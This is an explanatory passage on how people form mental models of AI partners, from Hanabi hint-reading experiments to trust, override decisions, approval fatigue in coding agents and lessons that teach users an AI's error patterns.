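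An observer can take the stance without claiming anything about what the system really is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a practical strategy and warns against treating its success as evidence that a system has intentions. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that sometimes deceive one another, defends it on the same grounds. An observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who does not.

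For a learned agent, the stance works best when the observer knows what training rewarded and the situation has one obviously good move. That is why 80 of 86 people predicted the winning move in the noughts-and-crosses study. The stance works badly when the agent's estimates are poor, as with the tank that attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest enemy. It also works badly when several moves are equally good, because knowing the agent's goal doesn't help an observer predict which of ten identical levers it will pull.

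An agent trained through self-play may behave in ways that make sense only if its partner is a copy of itself, as with the Overcooked agent that stood waiting beside a finished soup. A player could predict this agent's behaviour by treating it as if it wrongly believed that its partner plays exactly as it does. This helps less in Hanabi, where a copy's response to a red hint is arbitrary.

Reading the wrong meaning into hints can be worse than reading none. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a post announcing a Hanabi research platform, reports that self-play agents trained separately can average as little as two or three points when they play together, while a simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random averaged 5.1.

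### An agent that plans its hints

In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017), Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba built an agent for people who take the intentional stance. They used two of the maxims that the philosopher H. P. Grice said people follow in conversation: remarks should be relevant and unambiguous.

On its turn, the agent first decides what the human should do with each card in their hand: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if they like. It then predicts how the human would respond to each possible hint. It assumes that people act only on the cards a hint points to, playing such a card if it could be playable and otherwise discarding it if it could be expendable. The agent rejects any hint that would lead the human to play or discard the wrong card. It scores each remaining hint by adding 3 points for each card the human should play, 2 for each useless card and 1 for each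 expendable card they would discard, and gives the hint with the highest total.

Suppose the human starts a game with a red 1, a red 4, a green 3, a blue 4 and a white 5. Only the red 1 is playable. The hint "red" points to two cards that could each be a red 1. The agent rejects this hint because it predicts that the human might play the red 4. The hint "4" would lead to two harmless discards, so it scores 2. The hint "1" points only to the red 1 and scores 3, so the agent gives it.

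Eger and colleagues compared three agents. Outer, the baseline, is adapted from an earlier rule-based design and does not predict what its partner will do with a hint. Intentional plans its hints as described but plays its own cards only when it is certain of them. Full also reads intentions into the hints it receives. If a hint points to a card that might be playable, Full plays it.

In simulations, two copies of Full averaged 17.1 points. Two copies of Intentional averaged 12.6, because neither copy acted on what the other implied. Full and Outer together averaged only 6.9. Outer sometimes gives a random hint when it has nothing better to do, and Full mistakes that hint for a deliberate instruction.

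### What players thought of their partners

The experiment with people had 224 participants, mostly keen board-game players. Each played a first game with one of the three agents, chosen at random, without being told which. Participants paired with Intentional scored higher than those paired with Outer (p < 0.0001) or Full (p = 0.03). Those paired with Full scored higher than those paired with Outer, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Participants could then play more games, with a newly drawn agent each time. Over all 1,211 games, Full was clearly better than Outer and no longer significantly different from Intentional.

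After the first game, participants rated how intentional the agent's play had seemed. Those who gave higher ratings also tended to enjoy the game more (a rank correlation of 0.45) and to think the agent more skilful (0.52). Eger and colleagues take this as evidence that people prefer agents that act intentionally. The correlations could also come from a halo effect, in which people who did well rated everything about the agent higher. They do not show whether players could tell the agents that planned their hints from the one that did not.

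For *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) built a Hanabi agent around implicature, the information that a remark implies beyond its literal content. They compared it with a baseline based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports that, in the study's 246 completed surveys, 41% of the people paired with the implicature agent judged their teammate to be human, compared with 24% of those paired with the baseline.

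If the surveys were split evenly, that is about 50 people against 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Both groups played with a program, so everyone who said "human" was wrong. The mistake would do little harm with the implicature agent, since a player who reads its hints as a person's will often read them correctly. With the baseline, the same mistake would lead a player to look for implications that weren't there. The implicature agent illustrates Dennett's point that a false belief about what a partner is can still let a player predict what it does.

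### Reading one hint

A player who does not know how a partner chooses its hints can start with a guess and revise it. Suppose a player thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the agent hints as people do, in which case a hinted card is playable 90% of the time. Otherwise the hints are arbitrary, and a hinted card is playable 40% of the time. The chance that the first hinted card is playable is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75,

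so the player plays it. If it fails, the player should ask how likely that failure was under each possibility. It had a 10% chance if the hints are human-like and a 60% chance if they are arbitrary. By Bayes' rule, the belief in human-like hints falls to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28.

The next hinted card then has a 54% chance of being playable. If that card fails too, the belief falls to 0.06 and the chance for the card after it falls to 43%.

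Each misplay divides the odds of human-like hinting by six, while a success multiplies them by only 2.25, so it takes more than two successes to make up for one misplay. The order of events therefore matters in practice. A player who has had two successes puts the probability of human-like hinting at 0.92. One misplay lowers this to 0.66, a second lowers it to 0.25, and a third ends the game.

Players also stop getting evidence from hinted cards when they stop playing them. Someone who refuses to play a card with less than an even chance of success would stop after those first two misplays, and would learn nothing more even if the agent had been hinting sensibly all along.

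### Do people update that fast?

Nobody seems to have asked Hanabi players to report this belief after each hint, but the records of the 2017 games give some indirect evidence. The public logs from Eger and colleagues include games played after the paper was written, and Fukushima and colleagues analysed 15,472 human plays from these logs. For each play, they calculated the literal failure probability, the chance that the card would fail given only what the hints literally said and which cards the player could see. They did the same for games between people on hanab.live.

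| Partner | Expected failures, from literal content | Actual failures | Failures if the player had chosen the literally safest card | Failures when the player played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 15.6% | – |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 23.0% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 30.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, although their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. They played a card immediately after 60% of Outer's hints, compared with 57% of Full's and 56% of Intentional's. A player who had stopped trusting Outer's hints should have become more cautious. With Full and Intentional, cards that looked riskier failed less often than the literally safest card, but with Outer they failed about as often.

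This suggests that people updated much more slowly than in the worked example, but there are reasons for caution. The averages cover whole games, so they could hide a change of mind after the second misplay. Two participants supplied 53% of the plays, although the differences in failures between Outer and the other two agents also appeared among people who had played with more than one of them. Outer also gave players a harder problem than the example does. With the table's failure rates, rounded to 8% for a partner that plans its hints and 31% for Outer, the belief would fall from 0.70 to 0.38 after one misplay and 0.13 after two.

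Players also had to start learning about their partner again in each game, because the partner changed at random without their knowing. Two of the three agents planned their hints, so a prior of about 0.7 that the partner was doing so would have been right. Eger and colleagues found that as participants gained experience, their scores improved slightly with Full but fell with Outer. They suggest that players had learned to expect intentional behaviour and were then misled by Outer. If so, experience with the better agents made people worse at recognising Outer, as two early successes do in the example. However, the first games used only five fixed decks and the later ones used random decks, so part of the change in scores may be unrelated to players' beliefs.

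### Signals, habits and noise

The worked example gives the player only two possibilities, but with real agents there are at least three. A hint is a signal if the agent chose it for the effect it would have on the partner, as Intentional does. It reflects a habit if the agent's rules link its hints to the partner's cards without predicting what the partner will do. It is noise if the agent's choice of hint carries no information beyond the hint's literal content.

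Fukushima and colleagues prove that if the deck is fairly shuffled and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what each hint literally shows, then over many games a player who goes only by what the game has shown will fail exactly as often as the literal content predicts. They checked this with simulated partners that named the colour or rank of a randomly chosen card. Over 2.06 million plays, the expected and actual failure rates differed by 0.01 percentage points. A lasting difference therefore means that the partner's choices carry extra information, but this test cannot distinguish a signal from a habit.

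A partner's habit can be as useful to a player as a deliberate signal. In another simulation, the receiving program always played the newest card that the latest hint pointed to. Its partner, a rule-based agent called IGGI, prefers to point out playable cards but has no model of how the receiver will respond. The receiver's plays failed 31% of the time, compared with the 47% expected from the hints' literal content. The gain depends on the partner's habit, and was only about one point with the researchers' own version of Outer.

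Outer's hints in the 2017 experiment also followed a habit. According to the public code, it picks a playable card in the partner's hand and names its colour or rank at random, leaving out whatever it has already named for that card. In the earlier example, where the hand has a red 1 and a red 4, Intentional would never say "red", but Outer would half the time.

A player who reads "red" as a signal to play has an even chance of choosing the red 4 and losing a life. A player who dismisses it as noise has two cards that are each about 30% likely to be playable. Someone who knows the habit can infer that at least one of the red cards is playable and that Outer's next hint will give that card's rank. Giving a hint and waiting uses a turn and a token, but they then know for certain which card to play.

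A player who mistakes an agent's habit for a deliberate signal may misread unfamiliar hints. If the agent chooses hints for their effect, the player can work out what a new hint means by asking what the agent is trying to achieve. If it hints out of habit, its hints have a reliable meaning only in the situations its rule covers. This difference can be hard to see from outside. Cyclone, the agent described in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, gives weight to the human custom of using a hint to single out one playable card, but does not try to predict whether its partner follows that custom. It averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had not trained with, and a partner who took its hints for deliberate signals would usually have been right to play the card.

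The clearest case of people seeing a message that wasn't there involves cards that no hint had pointed to. Experienced human partners can signal such a card indirectly, for instance with a finesse. In games between people, plays of unhinted cards failed 22% of the time, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal content of the hints. When people played with the three agents, these plays failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. Some of these 778 plays may have been last-minute gambles. A plausible reason they failed more often than predicted is that all three agents tend to point out playable cards, so a card they have passed over is less likely to be playable. The agents did not intend this as a signal, but players who had noticed the habit could still have used it.

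People can also overlook intention that is there. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants read remarks that did not fit their context and that they believed came from either an AI or a person. They were less likely to take the AI's remarks as deliberate irony and more likely to attribute them to a misunderstanding. A Hanabi player who reacts this way to a puzzling hint will treat it as a malfunction and has no reason to check whether the agent does the same thing every time.

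## When do people override the AI, and when do they simply trust it?

A Hanabi player who has worked out that a partner's hints are unreliable still has to decide whether to play the next hinted card. A doubtful card may be worth the risk with three lives left and few cards in the deck, but probably not with one life left. A person with a good mental model of the AI can judge how likely it is to be right, but the decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be, how skilled the person is, and how much time and effort it would take to do without the AI.

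### The same doubt, different decisions

The acceptance rule for Marvin's game takes no account of a person's own mistakes, because the "compute" button is always right. A broader rule does. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, q the chance that the person would be right alone, and k the cost of the time and effort of working out the answer. Let S be the stake, the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one. Accepting is the better choice when

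pS > qS − k, that is, when p > q − k/S.

With Marvin's payoffs (q = 1, k = 4 cents, S = 20 cents), this again gives a threshold of 0.8. The other rows in the table are invented.

| Situation | Person's own chance of being right | Cost of working it out | Stake | Accept if the AI's chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin's game | 100% | 4 cents | 20 cents | 80% |
| A detail in a casual email | 90% | $1 | $2 | 40% |
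| The same detail in a contract | 90% | $1 | $100 | 89% |
| The contract, for someone new to the subject | 55% | $1 | $100 | 54% |

Suppose an AI gets this kind of detail right 60% of the time, and everyone knows it. The email writer and the newcomer with the contract should accept its answer, while the experienced person with the contract should work it out alone. All three have the same accurate mental model of the AI, but two of them knowingly accept an answer that has a 40% chance of being wrong. A deadline also favors accepting the answer, because it raises k.

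Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, argue that people judge their own ability poorly, and that an AI's low confidence is no reason to override it if the person is even less likely to be right. They had 293 online participants predict, with an AI's help, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their system estimated each participant's chance of being right by applying an approximation of that person's own decision rules to similar cases with known answers. It then steered participants towards their own judgment or the AI's, whichever was more likely to be right. These participants relied on the AI more appropriately than those guided only by the AI's confidence, especially when its recommendation was wrong.

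### Understanding the system but missing its errors

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether knowing how an AI works makes people better at catching its mistakes. They gave 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools 15 to 20 minutes each to write a cover letter for a job application. Participants could press a key to see up to five suggestions for how to continue, written by the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

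Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The second group scored higher on questions about how the tool worked, but their letters had more errors for their length (p < 0.05, a moderate difference), and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word written. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups.

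Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the tool seem more competent, so people trusted it more. They also offer a more charitable interpretation, that people with a deadline reasonably cared more about finishing than about polish. Most participants in both groups had noticed errors in the suggestions, so ignorance alone does not explain the mistakes left in the letters.

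The result is fragile. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group without the explanation and 11% of those accepted by the group with it. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The group that watched the short video also had 16 native English speakers, compared with 10 in the other group, although the researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions.

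The longer video explained where suggestions come from, which is little help in spotting a misspelled word. The study did not teach anyone that two in five suggestions contained a mistake, usually near the beginning, which would have given them some knowledge of the error boundary.

### The feedback trap

Overriding an AI can also deprive people of the evidence they need to keep their mental model of it accurate. Suppose an AI recommends which loan applicants to approve, and a lender wrongly believes that it misjudges self-employed people. The lender rejects them whatever the AI recommends and never finds out who would have repaid, so the mistaken distrust can last indefinitely. A lender who wrongly trusts the AI's approvals, by contrast, will see some borrowers default and correct the belief.

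Misplaced trust in the AI can also persist when following its advice hides the outcome. For example, a lender who refuses a loan on the AI's recommendation never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

A formula from *Verification Learning Theory*, a 2026 preprint by Christoph Trattner, can show how easily a person falls into the trap. Someone who has been told that an assistant is right a share ρ₀ of the time, and has since seen m right answers out of n, estimates its reliability as

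(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n),

where κ is the number of answers that the original statement is worth to them. Take a person told that an AI is right 90% of the time, which is true, and let κ be 5. They accept its answers as long as their estimate is at least 80%. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 4.5/6, or 75%, and they stop accepting.

People who stop accepting the AI's answers never start again if they see results only for the answers they accept. Of all the people who start this way, 19% would give up within two rounds and about 30% within 20, even though the AI is as good as they were told. If they see every result, someone who gave up after the first answer needs only two right answers from the AI to bring their estimate of its accuracy back to 81%.

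People can escape the trap only by accepting some AI answers that look like bad bets. This does little harm in a game but may be unacceptable in a hospital.

Experiments differ in how much people can learn about an AI when they don't rely on it. In the studies with coloured dots and ships, participants learned after every round whether the AI had been right, even if they had distrusted it. In Marvin's game, the button shows the right answer, but the worker has to compare it with the recommendation. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people chose either a person or an AI to solve each maths problem and saw only the chosen solver's result. Similarly, Overcooked players who take over the deliveries no longer see how well the chef would deliver.

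### Errors people see and errors they don't

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues compared people who received feedback with people who did not. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that an earlier group had got only 47% right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation tested how much the students now relied on it.

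With feedback after each conversation, students followed the model 67% of the time if it had been helpful and 21% of the time if it had not. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. They could not tell from the conversations alone which kind of model they had, which is unsurprising because they did no better than chance on the questions themselves.

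Students relied heavily on the model from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw it make mistakes. Similarly, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people changed how much weight they gave an AI's predictions after bad advice only if they had been shown the outcomes.

Once people see an AI err, they may reject it too quickly, a tendency known as algorithm aversion after *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Across the paper's five studies, 2,367 participants chose between a person's forecasts and those of a more accurate statistical model. In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer whose job was to predict how well business students would do. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the students' real results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did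 both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus, which was a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that came close enough.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a forecasting model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This fits the high expectations that Kelly and colleagues measured, since an error is more surprising from a partner expected to be nearly perfect.

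Participants had to use either the model or their own judgement for all ten forecasts, so they could not override the model for only some students. Rejecting the forecaster that was more accurate overall was therefore a mistake. The mistake resembles the effect of an over-generalised mental model, in which a few errors lead people to distrust the AI in every case. Participants who chose their own forecasts also got no feedback on those ten, so they had no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

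The 2015 paper on algorithm aversion concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that others often cite it as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. They found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. In a follow-up to the 2015 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

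Over-acceptance and aversion are compatible because people tend to accept an AI's answers when they cannot see its errors, and some stop using it when they can. The strength of that reaction varies. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, people who watched a diagram tool fail half the time bid only a few cents less for it.

### Does the final say help?

If people overrode an AI at the right moments, a person and an AI together would do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

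| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against the person alone | 0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

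They illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People with the AI therefore achieved most of the possible gain on birds, but on reviews they were less accurate than the AI alone.

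As with the blurred photographs, a person's own skill q may matter more here than a mental model of the AI. The results do not prove that mental models are unimportant, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments by type of task, type of AI and several other features, but not by how many rounds people had to learn the AI's errors or whether they saw the results. The experiments also predate most current AI models, and their results varied enormously.

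Combinations of people and AI did worse than the stronger partner alone in tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did slightly better in tasks such as writing or making images, though that gain could be due to chance (0.19). Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, as Overcooked players do when they divide the cooking. Their average result was positive (0.22), but it could also be due to chance.

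### Checking less as the AI proves right

The rule p > q − k/S assumes that people either take the AI's answer or work out their own, but often they can also check the AI's answer first. In Trattner's model, a person is more likely to check if the AI seems unreliable or if they are confident in their own judgment, and less likely if checking takes effort. The model leaves out the consequences of a mistake, although they ought to matter.

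The preprint concerns people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim, with an assistant that gives a verdict. Some tasks are copyable, meaning a person can answer them by repeating a correct verdict. Others require people to check the evidence, for example by asking which change to it would change the verdict. The theory predicts that people will learn more from an assistant known to make mistakes than from one that is always right, because the mistakes prompt them to look at the evidence. It also predicts that this advantage will disappear when the task forces everyone to check.

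Simulated people checked 16% of the assistant's claims when told it was always right, 40% when told it made errors but it made none, and 57% when told it made errors and it did. The 40% rate would be higher if doubt did not fade as the assistant kept giving right answers. By the formula above, someone told that the assistant is right 80% of the time, with κ = 5, raises that estimate to 97% after 24 right answers. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, not from observing people.

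Still, a fading habit of checking would explain how users respond to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. It was designed to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

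Approving an AI's requests without reading them can be reasonable. If one request in a thousand would cause two hours of repair work, reading each one saves about seven seconds on average, which may be less than the time it takes to read. If the damage would instead take 100 hours to repair, reading saves an average of six minutes per request. But a user who approves out of habit will approve both kinds of request without reading them.

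Experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

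Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A report in The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, gives the change less weight, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

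People who had learned roughly where the agent fails would be expected to produce this pattern, but it has other explanations. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between the September cut-off and the report's publication in February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it. The models behind Claude Code also changed during the period. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model to sort the reasons for interrupting. The records count the times people stepped in, but not the mistakes that nobody stopped.

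## Can people be taught an AI's weaknesses in advance?

People who learn an AI's weaknesses from experience make mistakes while learning, and may not discover rare weaknesses for a long time. The AI's developer has often tested it on thousands of cases and could warn users before they start. Such a warning helps only if the AI's errors form patterns that can be described in words, and if users can recognise new cases that fit the description.

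### From errors to lessons

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe this kind of teaching as a pipeline with four stages:

1. Run the AI on cases with known answers, and separate its successes from its failures.
2. Find groups of similar cases on which it often fails, and describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
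3. Turn the descriptions into advice about when not to use the AI, teach people the advice and let them practise.
4. Test whether the teaching worked.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) were the first to build all four stages, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software, IntegrAI, converts each photograph or question into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for groups of similar cases where using the AI is better for most of them, or where ignoring it is. It also needs records of how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI, because it looks for advice that would improve on what people already do. For example, if everyone already ignores the AI on a group of cases where it always fails, a lesson about that group would not help.

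A language model then describes each neighbourhood, based on 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The software finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples and has the model revise the description. One neighbourhood contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description included this detail.

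In each lesson, the learner works through one case with the AI's answer available, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next they read a description of the group the case belongs to, the advice for that group, and how accurate people and the AI are on cases in it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a group of cases deserves a lesson:

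coverage = the AI's errors in the group / all the AI's errors

error ratio = the AI's errors in the group / its right answers in the group

A lesson about a group with high coverage would warn people about many of the AI's errors, and if the group also has a high error ratio, the warning would rarely put them off a right answer. The table compares three invented groups for an AI that answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its last column shows how much a person who otherwise accepts every answer would gain, under the Marvin game's payoffs, by overriding the whole group.

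| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Gain from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about tax | 60 | 40 | 30% | 1.5 | $8.00 |
| Questions longer than two sentences | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 | $6.00 |
| Questions about old Danish coins | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4 | $0.60 |

The coins hardly matter, even though they have the highest error ratio. The long questions cover most of the errors but also include many right answers. The stakes determine how high the error ratio must be for overriding to pay. With Marvin's payoffs, it must be above 4/16, or 0.25. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the cut-off would be 1, and a person who overrode every long question would lose $12.

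Stringham and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.5, which means that the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They used existing human labels on the questions to check whether real models have any groups above this cut-off. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to recognise that group perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors, unless the labels miss other patterns.

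### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested their lessons on two tasks. In the first, an image-recognition model helped people decide whether a blurred photograph taken from a car showed a traffic light. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, and saw GPT-3.5's answer with a one-sentence explanation. Each condition had about 50 people, who judged 20 photographs or answered 15 questions.

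| Accuracy | Photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after practice with feedback but no descriptions | 80.4% | – |
| People with the AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the photographs, people who had taken the lessons did 5.4 points better than people who had not (p = 0.042). They also pressed the "use AI" button more often, for 26% of photographs compared with 17%. The people without lessons had still had some basic teaching, because they had read a summary of the AI's accuracy, including that it was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights and on 62% of those with one to four.

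The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than people, and because its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which warned people even without the lessons. Someone who correctly expects GPT-3.5 to fail on a question may still only be able to guess the answer.

### Knowing when not to use the model

Stringham and colleagues suspected two other causes. One was that the lessons described GPT-3.5's weaknesses badly. To check, they had a language model rate how well automatic descriptions matched known weak groups of questions, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Across several models and sets of questions, IntegrAI's descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.25. Descriptions from GPT-4o, which was given all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. Descriptions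 that score 3 are often too vague to teach. One of them described a weakness in abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning".

The other possible problem was the test, because accuracy with the AI's help depends both on knowing when the AI fails and on being able to answer the question oneself. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people only to say, for each of 20 exam questions, whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. The participants then took lessons based on the descriptions from 2023 and answered the same 20 questions again. Eighteen did better the second time (p = 0.0009). The effect size, measured much like Hedges' g, was 0.88, which counts as large.

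The average hides big differences between topics.

| Topic | Right before the lessons | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that no lesson covered | 0% | 63% |

All but one of the topics on which people's predictions improved were named in the lessons. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to topics they did not fit. People learned in one lesson that GPT-3.5 does well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have counted moral scenarios among them. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. Those numbers imply just 25 answers in each round. In another lesson, they learned that the model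 does badly on questions with calculations, and they apparently extended this to statistics and machine learning, where the model was more reliable than they came to think.

These are over-generalised mental models, like some of those in the Marvin game. With Marvin's payoffs, over-generalising a lesson about a strength does more harm than over-generalising one about a weakness, because it leads people to accept wrong answers rather than override right ones.

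The last row of the table raises doubts about the size of the effect. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and the expected answer to them was apparently "uncertain", which nobody could have known before the lessons existed. If the overall score counts these five like the rest, their 63-point gain adds about 16 points to the average. The overall gain was 20 points for people without a graduate background in computer science and 11 for the others, so there would be little or no average improvement on the other 15 questions.

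The study also had no control group, so participants may have improved at least partly because they had already thought about the same questions once. They were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because the researchers had first tried six online workers and trusted the answers of only two. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so knowing the weaknesses taught in the lessons is of little use now. Some participants still judged as few as 25% of the questions correctly after the lessons.

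### Warnings and explanations during the task

People don't have to remember a warning if it appears next to the case it applies to. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 online workers, who sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers made up the answers so that 95% were right on 20 ordinary cases, but only 40% and 20% on two groups of five. They told workers the AI was 90% accurate overall.

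On the reviews and the birds, workers who saw the AI's answers with notes did better than people working alone. They did not do better on the satellite images, which people labelled about 90% correctly without help. Workers who saw the answers without notes did not significantly beat people working alone on any task. But the difference between seeing the answers with and without notes was also not significant on any task, so the benefit of the notes is less certain than the benefit of the answers and notes together.

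The notes clearly helped with one group of birds, two similar kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart when working alone, but many followed the AI's wrong answers unless a note warned them. With the reviews, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the cases they warned about. This is odd because there were only two possible answers, so a worker who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on those cases would have been right seven times out of ten, compared with three for someone who always accepted it. Knowing that the AI was usually wrong evidently did not lead people to choose the opposite answer.

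Cabrera and colleagues think the notes also made people rely more on the AI when no note appeared, because its errors now seemed limited to certain cases. This may also be why people used the AI more after Mozannar and colleagues' lessons.

Explanations can also take up attention. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built a house in the video game *Minecraft* with a computer-controlled partner that fetched and made materials but could not build. The partner showed no explanation, a short phrase about what it was doing, or the whole decision tree that determined its next action.

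In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded or live play that stopped every two minutes for questions about the partner. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the partner's current decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next. In the second, 30 people built the house themselves. The researchers divided them into 13 slower and 17 faster players by how long they had taken to build it alone.

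The slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not help them. The faster players took longer with explanations than without, and longer still when the partner also displayed its guess about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the faster players already knew well enough what a helpful partner would do, so reading about it only distracted them. The researchers split the players into fast and slow groups after looking at the build times, and the groups were small. All the players, fast and slow, rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent, so ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use.

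The tree that best helped people predict the partner did not help them work with it, at least during the game. Showing the tree between games avoids distracting players. In a 2024 Overcooked experiment with 50 people, Paleja and colleagues let some players read their partner's decision tree after each game and edit it. These players' teams improved more than teams whose players could not edit the tree. But teams whose partners used ordinary neural networks, which nobody could read, scored higher because those partners were easier to train. All of the teams did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for cooperating. Editing also changes the partner, so the gains can't be credited to the players' understanding alone.

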